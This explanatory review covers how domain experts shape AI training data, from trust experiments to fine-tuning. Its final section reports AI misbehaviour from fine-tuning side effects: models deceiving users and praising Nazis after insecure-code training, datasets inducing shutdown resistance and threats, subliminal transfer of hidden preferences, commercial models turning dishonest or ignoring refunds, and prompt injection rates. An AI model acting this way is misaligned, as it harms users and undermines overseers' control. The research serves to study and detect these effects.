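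The first experiment used a weak model, trained on 16 emails, that was right about 76.5% of the time. Both kinds of feedback increased trust and reduced frustration. Explanations reduced trust and increased frustration, apparently because they revealed how poor the model's reasons were. The table shows the share of people who agreed they would feel frustrated if they had to use the model. Each group had about 30 people.

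| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 50% | 73% |
| Correcting labels | 27% | 62% |
| Suggesting words | 23% | 48% |

Seeing the model's bad reasons without being able to respond was the worst combination. The participants who gave feedback knew that the model wouldn't use it until they had finished reviewing, and they never saw an updated version. So the experiment shows that people dislike having no chance to respond, but not how they react when a model doesn't change in response to their feedback. On that question, Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams, in which people trusted a leader less if the leader ignored their input.

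The second experiment used a strong model, which was right about 94% of the time, and feedback no longer had a clear benefit. People who had to suggest words without seeing an explanation trusted this model less than people who neither gave feedback nor saw explanations. The researchers applied the feedback to the models only after the experiments, so participants could not have known how much it helped. Suggested words raised the weak model's accuracy by 9.7 percentage points but the strong model's by only 1.4.

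With the weak model, suggesting words made people think the model was less accurate, even though feedback made them trust it more. This matters for measuring trust because Honeycutt and colleagues use estimated accuracy as an indirect measure of it. Someone may think a model makes many mistakes and still trust it because she expects to be able to correct them.

Many participants also expected the model to improve by itself. Of the people who used the weak model and gave no feedback, 53% thought it would now get right an email it had previously got wrong. The same misconception could explain why people who read textbook passages thought an unchanging model was improving, but not why those who looked at faces thought it was getting worse.

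### Does the kind of task explain the results?

If Honeycutt and colleagues are right, people should trust a model less after correcting mistakes that have a clear right answer, but trust it as much or more after adjusting something that is partly a matter of opinion. The table compares this prediction with the results so far.

| What people changed | Is there a clear right answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|
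| Face boxes, 2020 | yes | trust fell |
| Face boxes, 2026 | yes | no significant effect on trust |
| Topics of textbook passages, with or without the list of words | topics yes, words partly | no significant effect on trust |
| Email labels, weak model | yes | trust rose |
| Words for emails, weak model | partly | trust rose |
| Words for emails, strong model, no explanation | partly | trust fell |
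| Forecasts of test results | yes | more people used the model |
| Forecasts of bicycle rentals | yes | more people used the model |

The evidence fits this explanation poorly. Whether an email is about hockey is as objective as whether a photograph contains a face, but people who corrected the labels trusted the weak model more than people who gave no feedback did. By this account, suggesting words should not have reduced trust, but it did for the strong model when people saw no explanation of its predictions. Honeycutt and colleagues also classify Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting task as subjective, although each student had a real test result and participants earned money for forecasts close to it.

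One could keep part of the idea by distinguishing what people know when they make a change. People adjusting a forecast didn't yet know the student's result, so they were making a judgement, even though the result later showed whether it was a good one. By contrast, anyone can see at once whether a box is around a dog. This distinction would explain the forecasts but not the emails, where participants identified the right topic 91% of the time.

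None of these researchers tested whether correcting a model's mistakes makes people remember them better. They could have shown participants some of the pictures again at the end and asked which ones the system had got wrong. If correction makes mistakes memorable, people who had redrawn the boxes should recognise more of the mistakes than people who had not, but not more of the correct pictures. The finding that suggesting words lowered perceived accuracy doesn't clearly support the claim, because those participants had to suggest words for every email, including the ones the model had labelled correctly.

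The quality of the model and the amount of work seem at least as important as subjectivity. People welcomed the chance to improve a model that obviously needed it, but lost trust when they had to do detailed work on an already good model without seeing the reasons for its predictions. This explanation fits the email experiments, but it is a guess made after seeing the results. It doesn't easily explain the 2020 result on faces, where correcting the system lowered trust even though it was wrong one time in five.

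### What differs when people edit data

Even if correcting boxes does lower trust, there is little reason to expect the same from sliders. Honeycutt and colleagues' participants had to give feedback on every picture, while a nurse using sliders decides what to edit and when to stop, without going through the model's mistakes one by one. The software then actually retrains the model, and the dashboard shows her the new accuracy, so she doesn't have to estimate it from the errors she remembers.

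Participants in *Explanatory Debiasing* corrected the records of individual synthetic patients, which is closer to correcting boxes, and their trust rose on average. But the mistakes they corrected came from the program that generated the patients, not from the model that predicted diabetes.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) is the closest test of whether control over training makes people rely on a model more. Cheng and Chouldechova let online participants choose the input factors or the algorithm used to train a model, and also repeated an earlier test of control over the predictions. According to *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), people became less averse to the model when they could control the learning algorithm or adjust the predictions, but not when they could change the inputs. Choosing input factors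 is much like using the switches on the Leuven screen, so this is some evidence that such switches don't make people rely on a model more. The evidence is limited because the participants were not experts on the subject of the data, and Cheng and Chouldechova report problems reproducing earlier results.

An experiment with nurses could measure reliance directly. After editing the data, each nurse would assess a series of new patients, first alone and then with the model's prediction, and the researchers would count how often the nurse accepted correct and wrong predictions. Half the nurses would work with the model trained on their own edits and half with one trained on a colleague's. If people rely more on a model because they shaped it, the first group should accept wrong predictions more often than the second.

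The new patients would have to include some of the kind the nurse had removed from the data. If she had excluded everyone over 70 because the records looked unreliable, the model would probably perform worst on those patients, and she might be the person least inclined to doubt the model.

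## How do domain experts shape the training data of a language model?

Domain experts shape a language model's training data by writing example conversations, choosing between answers, or stating principles that a program turns into further examples. Because the data is text, a nurse can't switch off columns or limit their ranges, as she could with a table.

### What replaces the table

An example conversation pairs a request with the answer an expert would want. *Generative AI in Heritage Practice* (2025) describes a project to make heritage guidance easier to read, where the ideal response in each example was an improved version of the text.

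A preference record holds one request, two answers and the expert's choice between them. Preference records suit tasks with many good answers, such as designing a web page, where recognising the better of two versions is easier than producing the best one.

Developers use a language model to turn an expert's written principle, such as "ask what the teacher has already tried before giving advice", into training data. The model writes conversations that follow the principle or revises answers that break it, and the developers train on the results. One sentence from an expert can affect thousands of examples, most of which she will never read.

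### Fine-tuning in brief

An expert can't write enough text to train a language model from scratch, so developers fine-tune an existing one on her examples. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. For a request $x$ and an expert's answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L(x, y, \theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_{\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

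where $p_{\theta}$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the expert's next token, $y_t$, after the request and the earlier part of the answer. A token with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.7. Training therefore makes the expert's wording more probable. With preference records, it makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

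As with the diabetes data, each example adds a term to a sum, but the parameters start from values learned from a huge amount of other text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that the model keeps using the general knowledge it gained from that text, though it loses flexibility after fine-tuning on highly specialised tasks.

Many projects use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. A weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. LoRA replaces it with $W + BA$. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a LoRA run with 1,180 examples took 13.6 minutes, and one with 1,003 examples took 4.9 minutes.

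Fine-tuning doesn't require programming either. *When Detection Fails* (2025) describes OpenAI's graphical interface as very easy for non-technical users, although it hides the details of the training. At the time, training cost $25 per million tokens for GPT-4o and $3 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Training three times over on a thousand conversations of 1,000 tokens each would have cost $75 for GPT-4o or $9 for GPT-4o-mini, so the main expense in a project of this size is the experts' time.

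### Eighteen experts and a simulated teacher

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how experts supply such data. For 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, Szymanski worked in a three-person team at a private American university. The team was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. She observed the team for 70.8 hours and interviewed the developers and some of the experts. The experts were consultants at the university's teaching centre, who give this kind of advice in person.

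The developers first wanted to record real consultations but gave up the idea because recording could discourage lecturers from coming and damage the trust that the conversations depend on. They then staged consultations with four volunteers, but the transcripts were full of fillers and short replies, and people don't talk to a consultant the way they type to a chatbot.

The third attempt worked better. The team built a chatbot that simulated a lecturer with a problem, and each expert typed advice to it. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, produced over 130 conversations in their own time.

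The team judged the experts' conversations useful for evaluation but too few and too similar for fine-tuning. The project manager called this judgment an "instinct", and Szymanski and colleagues do not mention any test of fine-tuning on these conversations alone. The developers expanded the dataset to 1,000 synthetic conversations that imitated the structure and tone of the real ones. They did not have time to evaluate the synthetic conversations directly, so they only assessed the model's answers after fine-tuning.

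The team could have asked an expert to read a sample of 100 conversations, which would have taken under three and a half hours at two minutes each. If she had found no bad advice, the team could have been about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the conversations contained any. In *Explanatory Debiasing*, healthcare workers at least saw the synthetic patients before the model learned from them.

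### Judging the chatbot

The team wanted a second language model to score the chatbot's answers using criteria from the experts. It held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, who revised a draft list of criteria. Several experts found it hard to remember they were evaluating the criteria, not the chatbot. They also couldn't immediately see how a change in wording affected the scores, though one of them had wanted to.

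The developers asked experts to rate whole conversations, but this was too tedious, so the developers did most of the rating themselves. An automated judge compared the fine-tuned chatbot with a standard GPT model. Its scores sometimes changed when its instructions did, and the developers revised the instructions until its rankings were closer to those of people. If most scores on a criterion were perfect, they tried another criterion that might show a difference between the two models.

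Szymanski and colleagues don't report which model did better. Even if the chatbot had clearly won, that would not have shown that the experts' conversations helped, because fine-tuning on any teaching advice might have had the same effect. Choosing criteria because they separate the models also makes a chance difference look larger. A better test would fine-tune a second model on 1,000 conversations generated without the experts' examples, and fix the criteria beforehand.

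### Fatigue and ownership

One expert completed two or three conversations in each session of 15 to 20 minutes. At that pace, the 130 conversations took about 15 hours of expert work, and 1,000 would have taken nearly 120 hours, or six and a half hours per expert. The simulator's problems became repetitive, and the same expert picked the more interesting ones to stay engaged. If others did too, the data contain too few of the ordinary questions that lecturers ask most. Experts suggested speaking instead of typing, which might reduce the strain but would bring back the messy transcripts.

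Some experts also worried about giving away their knowledge. One said of the simulator, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks". They accepted this partly because they trusted the university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial project. Szymanski and colleagues recommend consent forms that state how a team will use contributions, agreements that limit that use, and regular review of synthetic examples by experts.

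It would be difficult for an expert to withdraw her contribution. Deleting her conversations from the file doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. The team would also have to find and remove the synthetic conversations that imitated hers, then fine-tune again. It could find them only if it had recorded which conversations each synthetic one came from.

These experts had less control than the nurses in the steering studies. They supplied examples and criteria, but other people decided what to train on.

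### Copying one expert's judgement

Experts often disagree, so *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tried to make a model imitate one expert at a time. Nine experts, three from language research and six from the IT industry, had scored business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, had to predict the exact score the expert gave. The table shows the results averaged over the nine experts.

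| Method | What the model gets from the expert | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | nothing | 16.1% |
| Direct editing of weights | a description of her background and a few scored examples | 29.4% |
| Prompt with examples | a few scored examples | 27.1% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | her training set of scored proposals | 33.3% |

The editing method, AlphaEdit, calculates a change to the weights that produces the desired answers while disturbing the model's other knowledge as little as possible. It did better than fine-tuning for five of the nine experts, but never by more than 4.9 percentage points. Fine-tuning's largest lead for any expert was 25.6 points. Its average lead over editing was 3.8 points, which shrinks to 1.1 without that expert.

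Even this comparison is doubtful, because the methods seem to have been tested on different sets of questions. One expert's results for the plain prompt and for editing are consistent with 13 and 31 correct answers out of 90, while those for the prompt with examples and for fine-tuning are consistent with 36 and 39 out of 119. Other experts' results show the same pattern. Comparisons within each pair are safer. Editing beat the plain prompt by 13 points, and fine-tuning beat the prompt with examples by 6 (p ≈ 0.06).

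The 29.4% accuracy from editing may also be too high. When Lin and colleagues gave every expert the same number of edits, average accuracy never exceeded 25.4%, so the 29.4% probably combines results from a different number of edits for each expert. If the researchers used the test scores to choose those numbers, part of the gain is due to chance.

None of the methods imitated the experts well, and Lin and colleagues argue that the experts' own inconsistency is part of the reason. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, they gave the same score only 37.5% of the time, and the other scores moved by one point. The paper doesn't report how many scores were compared, but the percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so there may have been as few as eight. If the figure is roughly right, a model that matches an expert a third of the time agrees with her nearly as often as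 she agrees with herself. But the model's errors are larger, with 42% of predictions off by two points or more even after editing.

Explanations didn't help either. Adding an expert's stated criteria to the editing input lowered accuracy by 3 points on average, and adding her reasoning on examples as well lowered it by 5 compared with her background alone. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts may be unable to put everything they base their judgments on into words. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring, and researchers developed this kind of editing mainly for facts, so the result is weak evidence against written principles in general.

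Accuracy was above 33% for technical validity, market size and specificity, but below 10% for innovativeness, need and competitive advantage. Lin and colleagues explain that the first three depend more on the text of the proposal. This explanation seems odd for market size, because they elsewhere say that judging it often requires outside knowledge.

### Do non-experts edit fine-tuning data themselves?

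There seem to be no studies from 2025 or 2026 in which people without AI training edit a language model's fine-tuning data, retrain the model and inspect the result themselves, as the nurses did with the diabetes model. In the closest studies, experts provide corrections and researchers do the rest.

In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025), Wu, Swearngin and colleagues at Apple had 21 designers respond to web pages written by a model. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each of four feedback methods. A language model used the comments and sketches to improve the pages, and the researchers used the pairs of original and improved pages as preference records.

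| Method | Records | Researchers agreed with the designer's preference | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two pages | 1,063 | 49% | none or slightly worse |
| Writing comments | 152 | 57% | none or slightly worse |
| Drawing on the page and commenting | 181 | 64% | best model |
| Revising the page | 64 | 76% | better than the original |

The quickest method produced by far the most data, but no improvement. A designer who chooses between two flawed pages can't show what a good one looks like. The agreement figures make the difference look larger than it is, because it is easier to tell a page from its corrected version than to choose between two pages that a program has already picked as the best of 32. Six members of the research team judged the final models. They didn't know which model had produced which page, but they made only about 27 comparisons per pair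 of models.

Experts may also edit text without intending it as training data. Doctors correct notes drafted by AI every day, and a company could fine-tune its model on the corrected versions. But a correct edit can be a bad training example. If a doctor adds a laboratory result that the model never received, the note improves, but a model trained on it learns to write down results that are missing from its input.

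Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 notes from a deployed product and estimated that over 45% of the edited ones contained at least one such addition. They couldn't publish those notes, so they built a substitute from public hospital records. Three small models drafted discharge summaries, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match what clinicians had written. Fine-tuning on all the edits brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' but made them less faithful to the patient's notes. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When a program undid the unsupported edits before fine-tuning, the models kept much of the improvement and stayed largely faithful to the notes.

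Real edits might do less damage than the simulated ones. The drafts were much shorter than the clinicians' summaries, so the simulated edits added a lot, perhaps more than a busy doctor would. Even so, anyone who collects experts' corrections should check whether the model could have had the information the expert used.

### Changing the instructions instead

Changing a prompt leaves the model's weights the same, but to an expert it can feel much like changing training data, because she points out a mistake, explains it, and sees the model behave differently.

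Lee and Kahng built a tool for developing a prompt and its test set together. The tool generates difficult requests, and the user marks the model's answers as right or wrong and gives a reason. The tool then generates similar cases to test that reason, suggests a change to the prompt, and runs the new version on every case so far. In a study of content moderation, 16 students each spent up to ten minutes with this tool and up to ten with a simpler editor. Their prompts then classified 20 new comments that the students had labelled themselves. The average F1 score, which combines the share of problem comments found with the share of flagged comments that were real problems, was 0.69 with the tool and 0.56 with the editor (p = 0.02).

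The simpler editor also lacked the suggested prompts, so the growing test set may not fully explain the difference. Participants needed a university course in AI or similar experience, so they weren't complete novices.

The *Collaborative Editable Model* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts users' knowledge into the prompt. The program keeps a pool of text fragments, adds relevant ones to each request, and updates each fragment's value $v$ when a user rates the answer:

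$$v \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)v + \alpha p r$$

Here $r$ is the rating, $p$ is the fragment's estimated contribution to the answer, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate (0.03). Each fragment starts at 1 and leaves the pool if it falls below 0.5.

In the only test, the 2,578 fragments came from financial websites and forums, not from users. About 120 people with a background in finance gave 15,040 likes and dislikes. Tang and colleagues report that 76% of the fragments stayed in the pool as "high-value knowledge", but this is weak evidence of their quality. Each answer used three fragments, so the average fragment was involved in about 17 or 18 ratings, while a fragment that contributed nothing would need 23 ratings for its score to fall below 0.5. A specialised financial model agreed with 76% of the choices, but it also rated 74% of all the fragments as valuable, so random choices would have done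 almost as well. Tang and colleagues claim significant improvements in the model's output, but they don't compare answers before and after.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, a tool for experts who want a language model to score many records, such as patients by severity of injury. The model compares pairs of records and gives reasons, and Attune derives criteria from those reasons. An optimisation program then assigns the scores that contradict as few comparisons as possible, and Attune summarises the scores as readable rules. The expert can edit a rule or drag a patient to another score, and the recalculated scores must be consistent with her change.

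The table shows the share of scores that matched the experts' labels, first for an automatically improved prompt and then for Attune with the same feedback.

| Feedback | Injuries (86 records) | Essays (500) | Product relevance (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% / 60% | 12% / 18% | 54% / 56% |
| One example per score | 46% / 63% | 31% / 43% | 54% / 57% |
| Target distribution of scores | 44% / 58% | 46% / 61% | 52% / 64% |
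| Written rules | 78% / 86% | 41% / 58% | 56% / 62% |

Attune did better in every case. Its small gain from examples on the injury data may mean little. The program fixes the four example patients at their correct scores, so those patients alone would raise the accuracy if the researchers counted them. With the essays, six examples raised accuracy by 25 points, so the feedback clearly affected other records. Eight experts in fields such as healthcare and law later tried Attune and rated their sense of control at 4 out of 5 on average, but they had no other tool to compare it with.

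### Cost, speed and reversibility

| Route | Main cost | Time to see a change | Undoing a change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on experts' examples | experts' time | minutes of training, often after weeks of collecting data | restore the old model; removing one example means retraining | gains in several studies, but experts didn't run the training |
| Prompt with a growing test set | user's time | seconds | restore an earlier prompt | better match with 16 users' own labels |
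| Knowledge in the prompt | ratings and longer prompts | next request | delete the fragment | no before-and-after comparison |
| Adjustable scoring rules | many comparisons by a model | after recalculation | remove the rule | higher accuracy on three datasets |

Attune leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it compares about a quarter of all possible pairs of records, which for 500 records means some 31,000 comparisons before the expert can change anything. Its rules also apply to a particular set of records, while a fine-tuned model can answer new requests without further comparisons.

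The stronger arguments for prompts and rules are that an expert can read them and undo a single change. She can't read new weights, and fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to her examples. Fine-tuning makes more sense when she can show what she wants but not describe it, or when the examples no longer fit in a prompt.

The teaching chatbot's developers could have started with a simpler method, putting a few of the experts' 130 conversations into the standard model's prompt and keeping the rest as a test set. If the fine-tuned model didn't outperform the prompted one, they would have had little reason to generate a thousand more conversations.

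## Can people foresee what an edit to a language model's training data will do?

An expert who fine-tunes a language model on examples from her field may also change how it answers questions about other subjects. These side effects have surprised professional researchers several times. The best-known cases came from training on insecure code, old bird names and lists of numbers.

### Code with hidden flaws

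Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, on answers to programming requests. The users seemed inexperienced and asked for ordinary code, but the answers contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, even in conversations unrelated to programming, the model deceived users, gave malicious advice and sometimes praised the Nazis, as Evans recalls in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*.

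The team varied the dataset to find the cause. When they removed the flaws from the code, the misbehaviour disappeared. When they kept the flaws but had the user ask for them, for instance for a computer security class, it mostly disappeared. Training on flawed code therefore caused the misbehaviour mainly when the user in the examples hadn't asked for the flaws.

The trained model still gave normal answers some of the time, and repeating the training on the same data produced models that misbehaved to different degrees. Weaker models trained on this dataset showed much less of the effect. In a small survey, the team asked people who had not been told the result to predict it, and the respondents did not expect it.

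Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation. A language model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, and further training settles which of them answers the user. Each training example favours the characters who would plausibly have written it. Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of this:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

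Here $c$ is a character, $x$ the request and $y$ the answer. Suppose a model starts with a weight of 99% on a helpful character and 1% on a malicious one. The helpful character would give an unsuspecting user flawed code 2% of the time, and the malicious one 60% of the time. Each training example in which such a user gets flawed code multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 30, so its weight rises to 23% after one example and 90% after two. If the user asks for flawed code, both characters would supply it, so the odds hardly change. Real training is more gradual and leaves a mixture of behaviours, but this calculation shows why the wording of the request matters so much.

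*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier safety training. The two accounts are compatible, and Evans says nobody has a full explanation yet.

The effect occurs outside programming too. Marks and colleagues also describe models that behaved harmfully in unrelated contexts after training on incorrect answers to medical questions. A nurse is in a good position to catch that kind of fault because she can tell that the answers are wrong.

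### Bird names from another century

Betley, Evans and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it said that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. Medical knowledge would be less useful for predicting this change than with the previous dataset, because the bird dataset contained nothing harmful.

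Character selection explains this well, because most people who used those names lived in that period. Losing safety training should not make a model give the wrong number of states, so the erosion of that training does not explain the result.

### Numbers that carry a preference

In the third case, a person could read every example and find only numbers. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats the experiment with small open models.

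1. The researchers give a model a hidden instruction, such as "You love cats." This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher writes sequences of numbers, and a program removes any visible reference to the preference.
3. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of these outputs. The student never sees the instruction.
4. They ask the student 50 questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?", and count how often the answers express the preference.

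The student often picks up the teacher's preference. Related preferences can also become more likely, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), so a test for only the original preference can miss part of the effect.

Choosing a character is a less obvious explanation here, because cat lovers don't write distinctive numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes another mechanism. On this account, the hidden instruction acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, which is a change to a model's internal activity that pushes its behaviour in one direction. The instruction leaves faint statistical traces in the numbers, and a student that learns to reproduce them also acquires the vector.

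Other researchers disagree. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) lists several competing hypotheses, including one that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. Even then, the effect would still matter to small projects, because many of them use LoRA.

The same paper cites evidence that a trait can pass between different kinds of model through ordinary language, though this mostly doesn't happen with numbers. In projects like the teaching chatbot, synthetic conversations could therefore in principle pass on habits of the model that wrote them, even if an expert approved each one.

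### Thousands of ordinary-looking datasets

Researchers had found these cases by accident or built them by hand, so there were only a few dozen examples to study. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), of the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, automated the search in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They chose eight behaviours, including threatening the user, resisting shutdown, acting distressed and speaking as if from the nineteenth century. For each one, software produced candidate datasets of about 150 requests and answers, fine-tuned a small model on them, and favoured those that made the behaviour more common but still looked ordinary.

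The search yielded 9,119 candidate datasets. A stronger language model judged the fine-tuned models' answers again, and 6,575 datasets passed. One of them consists of everyday questions that have nothing to do with distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

A dataset could pass even if its effect was weak. The behaviour only had to appear in at least three answers and at a rate above the margin of error around the original model's rate. The stronger judge reread the answers the search had already collected, so it could correct the first judge's mistakes but could not rule out that the behaviour had appeared in those answers by chance. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that some side effects did not reappear when they trained on the same dataset again.

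Most of the effects are probably real. Ye and colleagues trained five other models on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets made the behaviour significantly more common in all five. The rate was 84% for datasets whose effect the automated auditors had predicted, but only 53% for those that every auditor had got wrong. The effects of some of the most surprising datasets may therefore have been hard to predict because they were unreliable.

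### How well researchers predicted the effects

Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of the datasets. Each person read nine datasets and chose one of the eight behaviours for each. One of the nine was an easy check that openly contained the behaviour, and four people failed it. The other 21 made 168 predictions.

After the study, the team found that many datasets caused more than one behaviour, so they decided to count a prediction as correct if it named any behaviour the dataset caused. Under this rule a random guess was right half the time, which means the average dataset caused four of the eight behaviours. The table also shows the stricter scoring they had originally planned.

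| Method of prediction | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the behaviour the search was aiming for |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did only slightly better than chance. They would have scored higher, at about 67%, by answering "resisting shutdown" every time, because 67% of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown. This also helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which usually gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour. The stricter scoring is a better measure of what the researchers and GPT-5.6 Sol could each foresee, and GPT-5.6 Sol still has a large lead under it.

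Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning simply made the small model more likely to engage with questions about shutdown, instead of giving disclaimers or stock refusals as it had before. If so, many very different datasets would have the same effect, and the effect would indicate little about their content.

The researchers' predictions were worst for the datasets that the automated auditors had also misjudged, at 5 points above chance, compared with 24 points above chance for the easiest datasets. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two groups, but the sentence before it and the chart make the order clear.) The researchers were right more often when they were more confident.

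Participants didn't read the datasets very closely. The screen showed ten examples and offered the rest on request, but people looked at more than ten in only 35% of trials, and the median time per dataset was 2.6 minutes. Ye and colleagues argue that lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores. They may be right, but the experiment mostly tested how well people predict after a quick look at a sample, and an expert reviewing her own project could spend an afternoon on 150 examples.

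### What it means if the data look harmless

The study included no nurses or teachers. They would probably not do much better than people who train models for a living, because predicting an edit's effect requires understanding how models generalise. Knowing the subject helps someone judge whether an answer is correct and suitable, but not foresee that training on a set of correct answers will make a model apologise too much.

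The participants also had the advantage of knowing that each dataset had a side effect and that it was one of eight. Someone reviewing real data has to consider every possible side effect, and the possibility that there is none.

Ye and colleagues selected datasets with side effects that were hard to spot, so their results don't show how common such datasets are in ordinary work, or that most edits are dangerous. Suppose that five of every 100 datasets have a harmful side effect, and that a reader rejects two of those five along with ten of the 95 harmless ones. Of the 88 she approves, three are harmful. Her approval lowers the risk only from 5% to 3.4%, but the risk was small to begin with. If half of all datasets were harmful, about 40% of those the same reader approved would be harmful, so her approval would provide little assurance.

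The datasets were also small and synthetic, and the tests covered single answers, not long conversations. Side effects in a large training run may work differently.

### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, in business skills and in resisting hostile AI agents. It discovered that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", according to the *System Card* (2026) for the model's successor, Opus 4.8, a report on that model's abilities and safety. Anthropic left the training out for Opus 4.8.

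Ye and colleagues describe the cause of the dishonesty as a business skill dataset. Anthropic describes it as training, and mentions the case as an example of how it monitors different training environments. An environment is a simulated task in which a model acts and receives a score, so there may have been no list of examples for a person to read beforehand. The system card also doesn't report how much of the dishonesty came from this training.

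Removing it had a downside in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. Opus 4.8 did not show its predecessor's misconduct there, but it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. The table shows the final balances at two settings for how much work the model puts in.

| Setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
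|---|---|---|
| High effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 was also more honest in other tests. In one test of overconfidence, its rate of bad behaviour was a tenth of its predecessor's. But Anthropic changed other things between the two models, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the removal.

*Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, suggests that the missing training also weakened the new model's resistance to prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in a file or web page). This is plausible because the training had covered hostile agents. In coding tasks without extra safeguards, 7.0% of first attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded when it could reason before acting, compared with 2.3% on Opus 4.7. In a web browser, however, attacks succeeded less often against Opus 4.8 (31.5%) than against Opus 4.7 (40.0%).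 The testers had developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, which probably raised the success rate against that model.

Anthropic wrote that it was working on training that would improve business skills without the dishonesty. The problem seems hard. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Andon Labs later found that Claude Opus 5 ignored customers' refund requests to save money. It paid $8.54 in refunds over six simulated runs, while a competing OpenAI model paid $655 and still won. Opus 5 also recognised that price-fixing could be illegal, but then proposed similar arrangements. It isn't clear whether training in business skills caused this behaviour this time.

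Even a developer with many specialists and extensive testing found this side effect only by looking at the trained model. A small team that fine-tunes a model for a hospital or a school would probably run fewer tests and might never notice it.

### Tracing a behaviour back to the data

After a model misbehaves, its developers can try to find the training examples responsible. One way is to use influence functions, which estimate how the model would change without a given example. Roger Grosse and colleagues applied them to large language models in 2023. Another way is to train many models on different random parts of the data and see which examples tend to be present when the behaviour appears. This is practical with 150 examples and a small model.

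Such a list would help an expert, who could read the ten most influential examples instead of all 150. It works best when a few examples cause most of the problem. In the experiment with number sequences, each line probably contributes very little, so deleting the top ten would leave almost all of the effect. Even with a correct list, she might not know what to change if one of the top examples were an ordinary question about cooking.

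Tracing also starts from a behaviour somebody has noticed, so people can use it to explain a side effect but not to discover one.

### Screening the data before training

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity inside a model that control character traits, such as flattering users or making up facts. To find the pattern for a trait, researchers compare the model's average internal activity when it shows the trait with the average when it doesn't. They can then run training examples through the model and flag those that push its activity towards the trait. This could catch an example that looks harmless to a reader. But someone has to choose the traits first, so a developer worried about flattery wouldn't have checked whether the examples make the model act as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

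Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, aims to cover more behaviours at once. Its *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the company can accurately predict from preference records which behaviours training will strengthen or weaken, trace them to the data responsible, and reshape the dataset. This would suit domain experts well, because choosing between two answers is one of the main ways they contribute. An independent test would be valuable, since Goodfire is reporting the accuracy of its own method.

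A third approach trains a model to predict its own generalisation from a set of examples. *Training model to predict its own generalization* reports that one such tool hasn't been validated on cases truly hard to predict, partly because there weren't enough of them. The 6,575 datasets should help with that shortage.

The easiest method is to ask a strong language model what a dataset will do, and Ye and colleagues measured how well this works. When three models each chose from the list of eight behaviours, all three missed the intended one for 20% of the datasets, compared with the 67% expected from random, independent guesses. When a single model had no list and could make four guesses, it missed the intended behaviour for 19% of the datasets. These figures slightly overstate the failures, because some of the "wrong" guesses named other behaviours that the dataset did cause.

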